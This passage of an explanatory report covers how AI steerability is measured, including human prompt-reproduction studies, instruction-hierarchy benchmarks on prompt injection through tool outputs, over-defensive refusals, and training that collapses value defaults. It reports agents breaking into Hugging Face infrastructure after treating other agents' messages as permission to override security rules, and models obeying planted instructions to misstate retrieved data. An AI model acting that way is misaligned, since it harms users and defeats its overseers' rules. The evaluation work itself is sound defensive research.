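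The producibility gap is the difference in value to the user between the best possible output and the best output the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference in value between the best output the model can produce and the one the user gets. Suppose the ideal headline for an article is worth 10 to an editor, the best headline the model can write is worth 9, and the editor ends up with one worth 6. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3, so a model that is easier to direct would help this editor more than one that can write better headlines.

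By this definition, a model that could produce only one output would be perfectly steerable. If its only headline is worth 3, the editor gets 3, the best the model can do. The steerability gap is 0, but the producibility gap is 7. Vafa and colleagues therefore insist on reporting both gaps. They demonstrated the trade-off with an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, by restricting the random numbers it starts each picture from. As the number of starting points fell, users came closer to reproducing a picture the model had made earlier, but the model became less able to match pictures made by other models.

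The one-output model would score differently on the other measures. Its steerability index would be 0, because no prompt moves it from its default. Its steering error would usually be large, because that score includes whatever the model cannot produce. In Vafa and colleagues' sense, "perfectly steerable" only means that users lose nothing through prompting.

### Asking people to reproduce an output

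Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing what each user wants and finding the best output the model could give them. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model produce an output, showing it to a participant, and asking them to get the same model to reproduce it. The goal is then known and the model can produce it, so any distance between the participant's result and the goal is the steerability gap. Other people judge how close the participant came.

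The researchers first tried this with ten image models. They used 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts to reproduce each image they were given and revised their prompt after seeing each result. Judges were dissatisfied with 60% of the reproductions and found the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress.

Participants' best attempts were noticeably better than their first, but this would happen even if they learned nothing, since the best of five varied attempts usually beats the first by luck. To estimate how much of the improvement was luck, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the participant's first prompt, without the goal or any of the images, and asked for variations on it. With as many attempts as the participants had, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, so random variation accounts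 for roughly half of the participants' apparent skill in revising prompts. With 20 attempts, the blind rewrites achieved 87% of the human improvement.

Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, since in 54% of cases judges thought that a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made. When participants instead chose between suggested variations of an image, and a program had learned how different to make the suggestions, the improvement from first to last image was more than twice as large as when they rewrote their prompts.

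### The headline study

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with five language models. Each model rewrote real news headlines in a particular style and tone, and these rewrites became the goals. Participants saw the original headline and the goal, and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn the original into the goal. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal, so that they couldn't simply tell the model to repeat it. In total, 62 people worked on 118 goals, and 70 others gave 2,030 ratings.

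One original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before. The goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article about an artist's new work, and the first result already contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then asked for a more artistic first half and a less scientific tone, and the headline moved away from the goal. The fifth version named Michael Gandolfini, as the goal did, but had lost the academic style.

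| Model | Average satisfaction (1 to 4) | Very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |
| All | 2.54 | 18% | 47% |

Average satisfaction was almost exactly at the middle of the scale, and revising the prompt didn't help overall. The study can't rank the models, because each was tested on only about 24 goals and the difference in satisfaction between the best and the worst, 0.17, is about one and a half times its standard error. Among ten possible pairs of models, one gap as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59% and GPT-4o's 40% could easily arise by chance. All five models date from 2024, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

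The task is also harder than ordinary use in some ways. Participants had to hint at the word "progeny", which an editor could type into the headline. Only one headline counted as ideal, though most editors would accept many. The dissatisfaction may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to describe a sentence without using its words.

Two controls would help to interpret the results. One is the blind rewriting from the image study, which Vafa and colleagues did not repeat for headlines. The other is to give the model the prompt that originally produced the goal headline and have the judges rate the new headline. Because a model's output can vary for the same prompt, even this prompt might not reproduce the goal headline. If the new headlines averaged 2.8, the participants' score of 2.54 would be nearly as good as anyone could get with a prompt, and would not be a sign of poor steerability.

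The finding that the last attempt was no better than the first is consistent with the gains from best-of-N sampling, because Chang and colleagues keep the best attempt, while this comparison uses only the first and last. A participant whose second headline was excellent and whose fifth was poor counts as having made no progress. Users can go back to an earlier version, so an evaluator should also report the best attempt and use blind rewrites to show how much of the gain is luck.

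### What a scorer and a reader each notice

A rule-based scorer can detect changes that few readers would notice, such as a rise in a long text's formality from 0.40 to 0.50. Scoring thousands of texts can show that a model nearly always drifts in the same direction. The scorer can also identify which attribute changed. The judges in the headline study reported only how satisfied they were and which headline was closer, so their ratings don't show whether the tone, length or word choice was at fault.

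A reader notices problems that the test's formulas don't measure, such as a changed meaning, an invented fact or an absurd style. Chang and colleagues checked only whether each rewrite kept the original's subject. An LLM judge compared the two texts, and a person reviewed the cases it flagged. They rejected at most 6 of the 2,048 rewrites in any test.

A score can differ from a reader's judgment even for an attribute that the scorer measures. For example, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had to make a news article about a singer much more informal without changing anything else. It added many expressions such as "like" and "totally". Formality fell from 0.57 to 0.00, almost exactly as requested, but reading difficulty rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. The filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which alone adds 0.39 × 10 = 3.9 grades, while slightly shorter words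 lowered the result by only 1.2. This measured rise in difficulty accounted for all of the remaining steering error of 0.267, although most readers would probably not find the informal version nearly three grades harder.

A template gives every model the same words, so differences between models can't come from the prompting, but the scores don't show how well people would steer the models. With human participants, the results depend on their skill and patience as well as on the model. An evaluator can compare two ways of steering by keeping the model fixed. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people tried both a chat window and a set of style sliders with the same small Qwen model.

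An evaluator can combine the two approaches. The model rewrites a paragraph, which guarantees that the goal is possible. Participants try to reproduce the rewrite, a program places each attempt in the goal space, and other people rate how close it is to the rewrite. Headlines are too short for this, because the measure of lexical diversity is only valid for texts of at least 50 words. If the program measures a small error but the raters consider the attempt far from the rewrite, the goal space is missing something that matters to them. If the raters consider it close but the measured error is large, the error may be in an attribute they don't care about, or the formula may be flawed.

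## Measuring which instruction prevails when instructions conflict

The tests described so far give a model instructions from one source and score it on how well it follows them. In practice, a model often receives text from several sources, such as a company's system prompt, a user's message and an email or web page it has opened. If instructions from two sources contradict each other, an instruction hierarchy determines which should prevail.

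A model passes a hierarchy test by not following the lower-ranked source when instructions conflict. For example, a steerable model answers in French when the user asks it to, but it should ignore the same request on a web page that the user wanted summarised in English. Persona tests and hierarchy tests can therefore give high scores to opposite responses to the same sentence, which complicates their use as evidence about alignment.

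### The order of authority

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) credits Eric Wallace and colleagues with formalising the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The hierarchy gave several known security problems a common description, in which lower-ranked text overrides a higher-ranked rule. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that the model will read. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to abandon its rules, and in prompt extraction, a user gets it to reveal a confidential system prompt.

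OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out six levels:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can change through its own system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from the people who build applications on the model.
4. User: instructions from the people who use those applications.
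5. Guideline: defaults in the Spec that users and developers can override, even without saying so.
6. No authority: tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text or images inside other messages.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the order essentially unchanged, although OpenAI moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from the root level to the user level. The new version also covers preferences that a model infers from earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), these preferences never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The Spec describes OpenAI's goals, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company says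 its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Before scoring a response, an evaluator has to determine which instruction should prevail. Among instructions at the same level of authority, a later one replaces an earlier one, so if a user asks for a long answer and then a short one, the model should give the short one. A guideline should give way even to an implied request. In OpenAI's example, a user's request for the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing, so a test that scored the swearing as a violation would penalise correct behaviour.

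The labels also differ between sources. In most hierarchy tests, "system" means the system prompt. OpenAI would place the company that supplies that prompt at the developer level, and reserves the system level for itself. A test of "system over user" therefore mostly measures whether a business's rules hold against its customers' requests, and provides little evidence about OpenAI's root rules.

### Why tool outputs rank last

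A tool is a program that a model can call, for example to open a web page, search a mailbox or run code. The tool's output enters the conversation as text, like the user's message, but the user often didn't write it and may never see it. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page has not agreed to let the page's author direct the model. Under the Spec, the model must treat any instructions in the output as information. It can mention them but should not follow them.

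A higher-ranked source can give some of its authority to a tool or quoted text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style but ignore anything that would change the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a closing thank-you and any shipping discount the customer asks for. The model should add the thank-you and refuse a request for free shipping. It fails if it follows both preferences or ignores both.

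A tool output can also gain authority without anyone saying so. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. OpenAI expects the model to judge whether to follow them based on context, including how much control the user has over the file.

McCauley and colleagues limit their benchmark to tool outputs that nobody has given any authority. This makes the right answer clear, but a model could score well by ignoring every instruction in every document, including project files that a programmer wanted it to follow. An evaluator who cares about both cases also needs tests in which the user or developer has delegated authority to the tool output.

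### How a conflict test works

A conflict test needs a higher-ranked rule and a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts it. For example, a shop's system prompt might forbid a word, and the user might ask the model to say it. A control test keeps the rule but replaces the request with a compatible one, such as a question about opening hours. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. Here, the model passes the conflict test if the word doesn't appear in its response, and passes the control test if it answers the question without using the word.

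IHEval, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains both compatible and contradictory instructions in system messages, user messages, earlier conversation turns and tool outputs. For its tool tasks, the researchers wrote the tool call and the tool's output in advance, so the model only had to produce the next message. This makes the comparison fair because every model reads the same text, but it doesn't test what a model does when it chooses its own actions.

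IH-Benchmark, from July 2026, covers both situations. It has 2,323 conflict tests and 365 controls, divided into two tracks:

| | Conflict tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt over user | 499 | 299 |
| User over tool output | 1,824 | 66 |

In the tool track, some tests use a conversation written in advance. In others, the model works as a coding agent, a shop assistant or a health support agent in a simulator that tracks the model's actions. The simulator puts the unauthorised instruction in the output of a tool that the model needs for the user's task, such as one that returns a product description.

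A model that chooses its own actions may never open the document that contains the instruction, and missing the instruction this way isn't evidence of resistance. McCauley and colleagues therefore checked how often the model called the necessary tool, which it did in 98.3% of these tests. In most of the remaining cases, the model produced an empty or malformed response, which counts as a failure anyway.

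The benchmark tests each rule in several variations. The system prompt states the rule briefly or reinforces it, the user asks directly for something forbidden or makes an ordinary request that happens to lead to it, and the tool output presents its instruction plainly or more elaborately. Most of the requested behaviours are harmless, because a model might refuse a dangerous request due to its safety training, regardless of where the request came from, and the refusal would not show how the model ranks sources of instructions.

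### Who or what decides whether a model passed

A program scores most of the tests by looking for forbidden words, identifying the language or inspecting the tool calls. For 1,103 of the 2,688 tests, the verdict depends at least partly on an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra, which gives the response one of four grades. The program converts the grade into a pass or a failure.

The researchers checked the judge against 300 responses that people had labelled, 60 for each of five scoring tasks. It agreed with the human labels on whether each response passed or failed. The check was demanding because half of the responses came from the two middle grades, where mistakes are most likely. But 60 responses per task are too few to rule out occasional errors. A judge that was wrong 4% of the time would still get all 60 right about 9% of the time (0.96⁶⁰).

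The four grades also separate partial failures from complete ones, which a pass rate does not. When models broke a rule on forbidden topics, about 40% of the failing grades were for complete violations and the rest for partial ones. When they followed an instruction in a tool output, about 87% of the failing grades were for following it completely.

All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But they report a perfect score for one model in the tool track, so their results don't look one-sided. They also plan to release the tests, scoring code and recorded conversations, which would let others check the verdicts.

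### Averaging without letting large categories dominate

If an evaluator just counts passes, the types of rule with the most tests determine the result. IH-Benchmark avoids this by averaging in stages. It groups the tests into 48 families, such as tests that forbid a word, and groups the families into seven categories, such as rules about format.

- Family score = share of the family's tests that the model passes
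- Category score = average of its family scores
- Track score = average of its category scores
- Overall score = average of the two track scores

Suppose a track has two categories. The first has two families of tests, and the model passes 90% of the 100 tests in one and 50% of the 20 tests in the other. The second has a single family of 40 tests, of which the model passes 60%. Averaging the family scores within each category gives 70% and 60%, and averaging those gives a track score of 65%. Counting all 160 tests equally would give (90 + 10 + 24)/160 = 77.5%, mostly because the largest family is also the easiest.

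Equal weighting is also a choice, and it can affect which model ranks first. The next table shows some of the 32 model configurations, each run five times on every test.

| | System over user | User over tool | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 77.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 55.2% |
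| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

GPT 5.4 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 when both tracks count equally. If each track counted in proportion to its number of conflict tests, Claude would lead by 98.5% to 97.4%. Neither weighting is right for every purpose. The tool track matters most for an assistant that spends most of its time reading emails, and is irrelevant if the assistant only talks to customers.

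### What IH-Benchmark found

Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models that did well in one track usually did well in the other (correlation 0.83), but Grok 4.20 was an exception. It followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, so an evaluator who tested only the system prompt would have rated the two about equally, but Grok also followed more than a third of the instructions in tool outputs.

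The 19 closed models averaged 88.7% in the system track and 79.3% in the tool track, compared with 78.6% and 55.5% for the 13 models with downloadable weights. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable model, beat most of the others, so the difference between the groups is a poor guide to any particular model. The benchmark's published results do not cover stronger models released since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

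The average results also depend on what the higher-ranked rule was about:

| The rule concerns | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as language and layout | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| What the model may disclose | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Whether it may use a tool | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| What it may use a permitted tool on | 91.5% | 76.7% |
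| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | – |
| Keeping to the user's task | – | 66.6% |

In the tool track, models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than at resisting changes to their answers. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time when a document contained an instruction to use another. This may be because developers train models specifically against leaks and harmful actions. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If so, the higher scores partly reflect trained avoidance of certain actions rather than a tendency to put the user's instructions first.

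Another possible reason is that an instruction about format seldom stops the model from doing what the user wanted. A model can summarise an email correctly and still add a sentence requested in the email. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the sender had no right to change the answer, even though the user got a summary. A reader who cares only whether users get their tasks done might consider the format scores too harsh.

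However, models resisted only 45.4% of the time when a tool output contained an instruction to misstate the information they had just retrieved. When a model follows such an instruction, the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

In the system track, models did worst on rules about whether they may use a tool at all, and compliance fell as the bans grew broader. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools but one 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool 53.2% of the time. The researchers didn't test why. Developers train models heavily to use tools, so a complete ban may conflict with a strong default behaviour, much like the reversed conventions in *Inverse IFEval*.

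### How much depends on the prompt

A hierarchy score depends on the prompts in the test as well as the model. For the tool track, the researchers used three kinds of system prompt. The average score rose from 63.4% with no warning about tool outputs to 69.3% with a brief warning and 76.2% with a detailed one.

| | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning | Track score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
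| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% | 32.6% |

Grok's track score of 61.2% averages three very different results, so it would mislead developers using any prompt but the middle one. Grok and Nova did equally poorly without a warning, but a detailed warning nearly solved the problem for Grok and hardly helped Nova. This means the system prompt can steer Grok's priorities. A low score without a warning therefore doesn't show whether a model is unable to follow the ranking or would follow it if warned.

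The average score also depended on how the tool output presented its instruction, falling from 75.4% with the plainest presentation to 64.0% with the most elaborate. Grok's score again moved in the opposite direction, rising from 50.6% to 77.2%, perhaps because an elaborate instruction is easier to recognise as an intrusion. A test that uses only one presentation could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

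The user's wording had a smaller effect. In the system track, models upheld the rule in 85.8% of cases when the user asked directly for something forbidden, and in 83.1% when an ordinary request led to it indirectly. The indirect cases matter for companies whose customers don't intend to break a rule and may not know it exists. In the tool track, where the user's request was always legitimate, models did slightly better when the user described the desired result (71.6%) than when they named the tool to use (67.7%).

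### When refusing counts as a pass

A model can obey a prohibition without being useful. For example, a model that works as a shop assistant and may not discuss competitors can comply by declining every question. IH-Benchmark counts a refusal as a pass when the rule is a prohibition, but not when the rule requires a particular action or content, and it always fails an empty response.

A model that refuses everything would fail nearly all of the controls. On average, the 32 models passed 96.6% of the controls in the system track and 98.3% in the tool track, so general unhelpfulness can't explain many of their passes when instructions conflict. But a model could still be helpful in the controls and give up as soon as it noticed a suspicious instruction in an email, which would protect the user but leave them without the summary.

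To find out how common this was, McCauley and colleagues had a judge examine 10,000 responses that had passed in the tool track:

| Did the response complete the user's task? | Share of passes |
|---|---|
| Fully | 79.0% |
| Substantially | 16.8% |
| With important parts missing | 3.2% |
| Not attempted | 1.0% |

Refusals therefore account for very few of the passes. Counting only responses that at least substantially completed the task would have lowered the average score in the tool track from 69.6% to about 67% (0.696 × 0.958). This estimate is rough because the check left out two families of tests in which the task is to take an action rather than report information.

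The researchers reported task completion separately from the pass rate, which is better than combining them. If passing also required completing the task, a failure could mean either that the model had obeyed the wrong source or that it had made an ordinary mistake. A single figure would also hide the difference between a model that resists 90% of the instructions but completes 60% of the tasks and one that resists 60% and completes 90%.

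### When a pass requires a particular refusal

Pass criteria can also be too demanding. The system track tested 99 rules, each written in three ways. The average score was 78.3% for the version that only stated the rule, 93.2% for the version that added clauses to reinforce it, and 85.0% for the version that also gave the model a set refusal to use whenever a user asked it to break the rule.

Lower scores on the third version, which had the longest instructions, don't necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often. That version also changed the pass criterion, requiring a response to both keep the rule and contain the set refusal. A model that kept the rule in 95 of 100 responses but declined in its own words in ten of those would score 85%, despite breaking the rule only five times. That is fewer than the seven times for a model that scored 93% on the second version.

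Some individual results may have the same explanation. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% on the second version to 41.1% on the third, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. DeepSeek may have broken the rules more often, or it may have kept them but ignored the script. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to score the rule and the refusal separately for each response, which requires no new runs.

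This also affects the main results, because the system track scores include tests with the scripted refusal. Part of the gap between the 84.6% average and a perfect score is therefore due to missing refusals. The versions without the scripted refusal are better suited to readers who only need to know whether a model keeps to its rules.

### Separating priority from ability

A raw score on a conflict test combines failures where the model followed the wrong instruction with failures where it couldn't have followed the right one anyway. For example, if the system prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and the model is bad at counting, it will sometimes fail even when the user's request is consistent with that rule.

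Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, correct for this by dividing the conflict score by the score on the same higher-ranked task without a conflict:

conflict resistance = score with conflict / score without conflict

If a model passes 80% of the conflict tests and 96% of the controls, its conflict resistance is 0.80/0.96 = 0.83. The conflict cost it about a sixth of the performance it would otherwise have had. Some other hypothetical models show how the raw and corrected scores can differ:

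| | Control | Conflict | Conflict resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 96% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Model F | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Model G | 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Model H | 80% | 88% | 1.10 |

Models E and F have the same raw score but different problems. E performs worse when an instruction contradicts the rule, so it needs to get better at prioritizing instructions. F performs equally well with and without a contradiction, so it needs to get better at the task. Model G has almost the same conflict resistance as E but fails four out of five conflict tests, which makes it too unreliable to depend on. The correction therefore helps find the cause of a failure, but the raw score better estimates how often failures will happen.

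Model H does better when instructions conflict, which Chen and colleagues consider a sign of over-defence. The contradiction seems to make the model more cautious, so it follows the rule more closely than it does with an ordinary user. A value above 1 can also arise if the two scores have different pass criteria. If refusing passes the conflict test but fails the control, a model that often refuses will get a high value even if it doesn't prioritise instructions well.

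A value of exactly 1 can hide failures, because gains and losses can cancel out. With 100 pairs of tests, a model might fail ten conflict tests whose controls it passed, and pass ten whose controls it failed. An evaluator with matched pairs should report both counts. This isn't possible for every test in IH-Benchmark's tool track, because its 66 controls serve as a shared baseline for 1,824 conflict tests.

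The correction changes IH-Benchmark's average results little because the control scores are high. The system track rises from 84.6% to 88% and the tool track from 69.6% to 71%. The gap between the tracks remains, so the greater difficulty of the tool tasks alone doesn't explain it. The correction matters more for small models and difficult tasks, where control scores are lower.

Readers need to take the same care with system-prompt adherence scores in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. A score of 95% could come from tests that count refusals as passes, or from system prompts with reinforced rules. Readers can't compare it with a rival's 90% without knowing the control score and the pass criterion.

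### Training models on conflicts

Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, used conflict resistance to measure the effect of training. They wrote pairs of instructions, each requiring a simple text operation on the message that contains the other. In one pair, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A program can compute both results exactly, so no judge is needed to determine which instruction the model followed. A response that matches neither result shows a lack of ability rather than a wrong priority.

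The researchers trained two small models on 9,544 such examples and tested them on other kinds of conflict from four benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark. Average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, which started higher.

A ratio can also rise because the score without a conflict has fallen, so the control results are essential. Averaged over eight sets of tasks without conflicts, performance rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma. Most of the improvement in the ratio must therefore come from better performance in conflicts. Conflict resistance exceeded 100% in a small fraction of cases, and the researchers recommend adding examples without conflicts to the training data to prevent over-defence.

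The trained models weren't tested against attacks designed specifically for them. The gains therefore apply to a fixed set of conflicts, and someone who could keep trying until an instruction worked might succeed more often than the scores suggest. IH-Benchmark has the same limit because its instructions don't change in response to the model's behaviour.

### Longer conversations and other agents

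IH-Benchmark gives a model a single user message per test, although the model may then call several tools. McCauley and colleagues chose this limit because a longer conversation raises questions that a simple pass criterion can't settle, such as whether the user has since changed an instruction or whether an early mistake makes a later one unavoidable. As a result, the benchmark doesn't test whether models gradually stop following a system prompt's rules over 100 rounds, as they do with personas.

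The two tracks also leave out messages from other AI agents. In 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. An evaluator could test for this by adding a track in which another agent gives the unauthorised instruction, with a control in which that agent only passes on information.

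## Finding out why a model does not follow the steering

A low steerability score shows that a model did not follow the prompt, but not why. The prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have misunderstood it, refused or kept to its default. These causes need different remedies. For example, a clearer prompt may correct a misunderstanding, but a model that refuses may need its refusals relaxed.

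In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied some of these causes by deliberately reducing steerability. They took models that followed requests well, trained each one towards one side of a disagreement about values, and ran tests during training to see what had changed.

### Three measures for each question

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and people reviewed. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The dilemmas cover six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each dilemma has two answers, one for each end, or pole, of its dimension. Both answers are reasonable, so a model has little reason to refuse either.

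The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. For testing, they held back all questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics. At regular checkpoints, they took three measurements on each test question:

- Default choice: the prompt mentions no perspective. The score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the answer it was trained towards.
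- Steerability: the prompt states a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and tells the model to follow it even against its own preference. The score is the share of questions on which the model follows both poles, each requested in a separate prompt.
- Recognition: the prompt states the same principle and asks which answer fits it better, adding that this is not a question about the model's own preference. The score is the share of questions on which the model matches both poles correctly.

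Dierking and colleagues call it a "won't" failure if a model recognises the right answer but doesn't give it when steered, and a "can't" failure if the model neither recognises nor gives the answer.

The steerability score requires success on both poles because a model with a fixed preference always succeeds on one. For example, a model that always chooses the detailed itinerary matches every request for predictability and no request for flexibility. It would score 50% if the results for the two poles were averaged, but it scores 0% when both are required. Requiring both also lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

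The answer order matters because a model may favour whichever answer is labelled A. The researchers therefore show the answers in both orders, record the probability of each letter as the model's first word, and average each answer's probability across the two orders. Suppose the prompt asks for flexibility, and the flexible answer gets a probability of 0.80 as option A and 0.40 as option B, while the detailed plan gets the rest. The averages are 0.60 and 0.40, so the model passes, although it would have chosen the detailed plan in the second order. A model that gave option A 0.80 regardless of content would average 0.50 for both answers and fail. Averaging cancels out a preference for one position, but it is more lenient than requiring the right choice in each order. The stricter rule is better for an evaluator who needs reliable behaviour in either order.

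### What training towards one pole changed

The next table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 on test questions. The last column gives the averages after a second round of training on recognition questions alone.

| | Before training | After training towards one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default choice is the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
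| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the first change default collapse, meaning that without steering, the model's answers concentrate on one perspective. This collapse was nearly complete early in the first of three passes through the training questions. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates and was below 1% by the end. The results for work and family were almost the same, so the models had learned to favour a value in general, not only on the topics they were trained on.

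A model whose default has collapsed to one side can still be easy to steer to the other. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a setting, β, that controlled how far training could pull the model from its original behaviour. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. Recognition followed the same pattern.

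Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, also found only a weak link between models' default preferences and their steerability. They gave models high-stakes dilemmas in which two values conflicted, and measured how well they could steer each model towards one of them. Steerability towards a value had a correlation of −0.243 with the model's own preference for it, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Models were slightly harder to steer towards values they already preferred, perhaps because those preferences had less room to increase.

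The mathematics of training on rewards explains how even a small majority can produce a one-sided default. If the two answers to a question differ in reward, the ideal result of this training is:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and one has a reward 0.1 higher, then with β = 20 the odds become e² = 7.4 to 1, and the model picks that answer 88% of the time. With β = 100, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. Dierking and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with simulated annotators who disagreed. At the strongest setting, a 75% majority produced a default that was 93% one-sided, about the same as with unanimous annotators (92%). Even a 55% majority produced a default 70% one-sided.

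### Answers in the model's own words

The training used only multiple-choice questions, so the researchers also asked the models to answer in a few sentences. An LLM judge rated each response from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is the requested pole. The table lists Llama 3.1's multiple-choice steerability next to its judge scores when asked for the pole opposite to the trained one.

| | Free text, opposite pole requested | Multiple-choice steerability |
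|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.28 | 88% |
| After 48 updates | 5.94 | 27% |
| After 1,314 updates | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| Final models | 5.12 | 0.9% |

After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained answer on almost every multiple-choice question, regardless of the instruction. In free text, however, they still leaned towards the opposite pole when asked to. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its free-text steerability until the last two checkpoints. An evaluator who tested only multiple choice would have wrongly concluded that these models could no longer express the other view.

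The apparent cause of the loss also differs between the two formats. In Llama 3.1 trained with rewards, a higher β made multiple-choice steerability fall faster. In free text, the loss grew with the length of training, and the models with the highest β ended up easier to steer than those with a low β (5.38 at β = 1,000, compared with 4.31 at β = 10).

### Whether the models had lost the ability

On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, but the models may still have known which answer the request called for. Their final recognition score was 11%, while a model that had only lost the ability to match answers with principles would be guessing and should score close to 25%. The lower score suggests that the models often gave their trained answer to the recognition question as well, even though they were told in the prompt that it wasn't about their preference. If so, the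 recognition test partly measured the strength of the default. The free-text results support this reading, because a model could hardly argue for a view that it no longer understood.

A model can also pass the steering test without passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both poles on only 76%. The gap was larger when Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions, using the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. Before training, the model was steerable on 46% of these questions and recognised both views on 13%. After training towards one group, steerability fell to 31% but recognition rose to 33%, so the two measures don't always decline together.

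The strongest evidence that recognition and steerability are connected comes from the recognition training. The researchers trained the final Llama 3.1 models only to say which answer fits a stated principle, for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90% on unseen questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

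Dierking and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two prompts are worded alike. Both state a principle, show two answers and require the one that fits. Recognition training may only have taught the models to pay attention to the principle again, which is most of what they need to do in the steering test. Free-text steerability also recovered, to an average of 6.63, so the effect extends beyond choosing letters. But that average excludes malformed answers, which made up 13% of the total and 79% in one of the twelve runs. A more convincing experiment would train recognition in a different form, for example by asking which view a paragraph expresses, and then repeat the original steering test.

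Another limitation is that the scoring method compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" even when the model is much more likely to write something else. After recognition training, seven of the twelve models gave the two letters a combined probability of less than 20%. The other five, which gave them at least 50%, averaged the same 95% steerability, so the main result probably holds. But the method can't detect refusals directly, because a model that was about to refuse would still get a score. Unwillingness can only be inferred from questions that the model recognises but doesn't follow.

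### Drawing out an ability or overriding a prior

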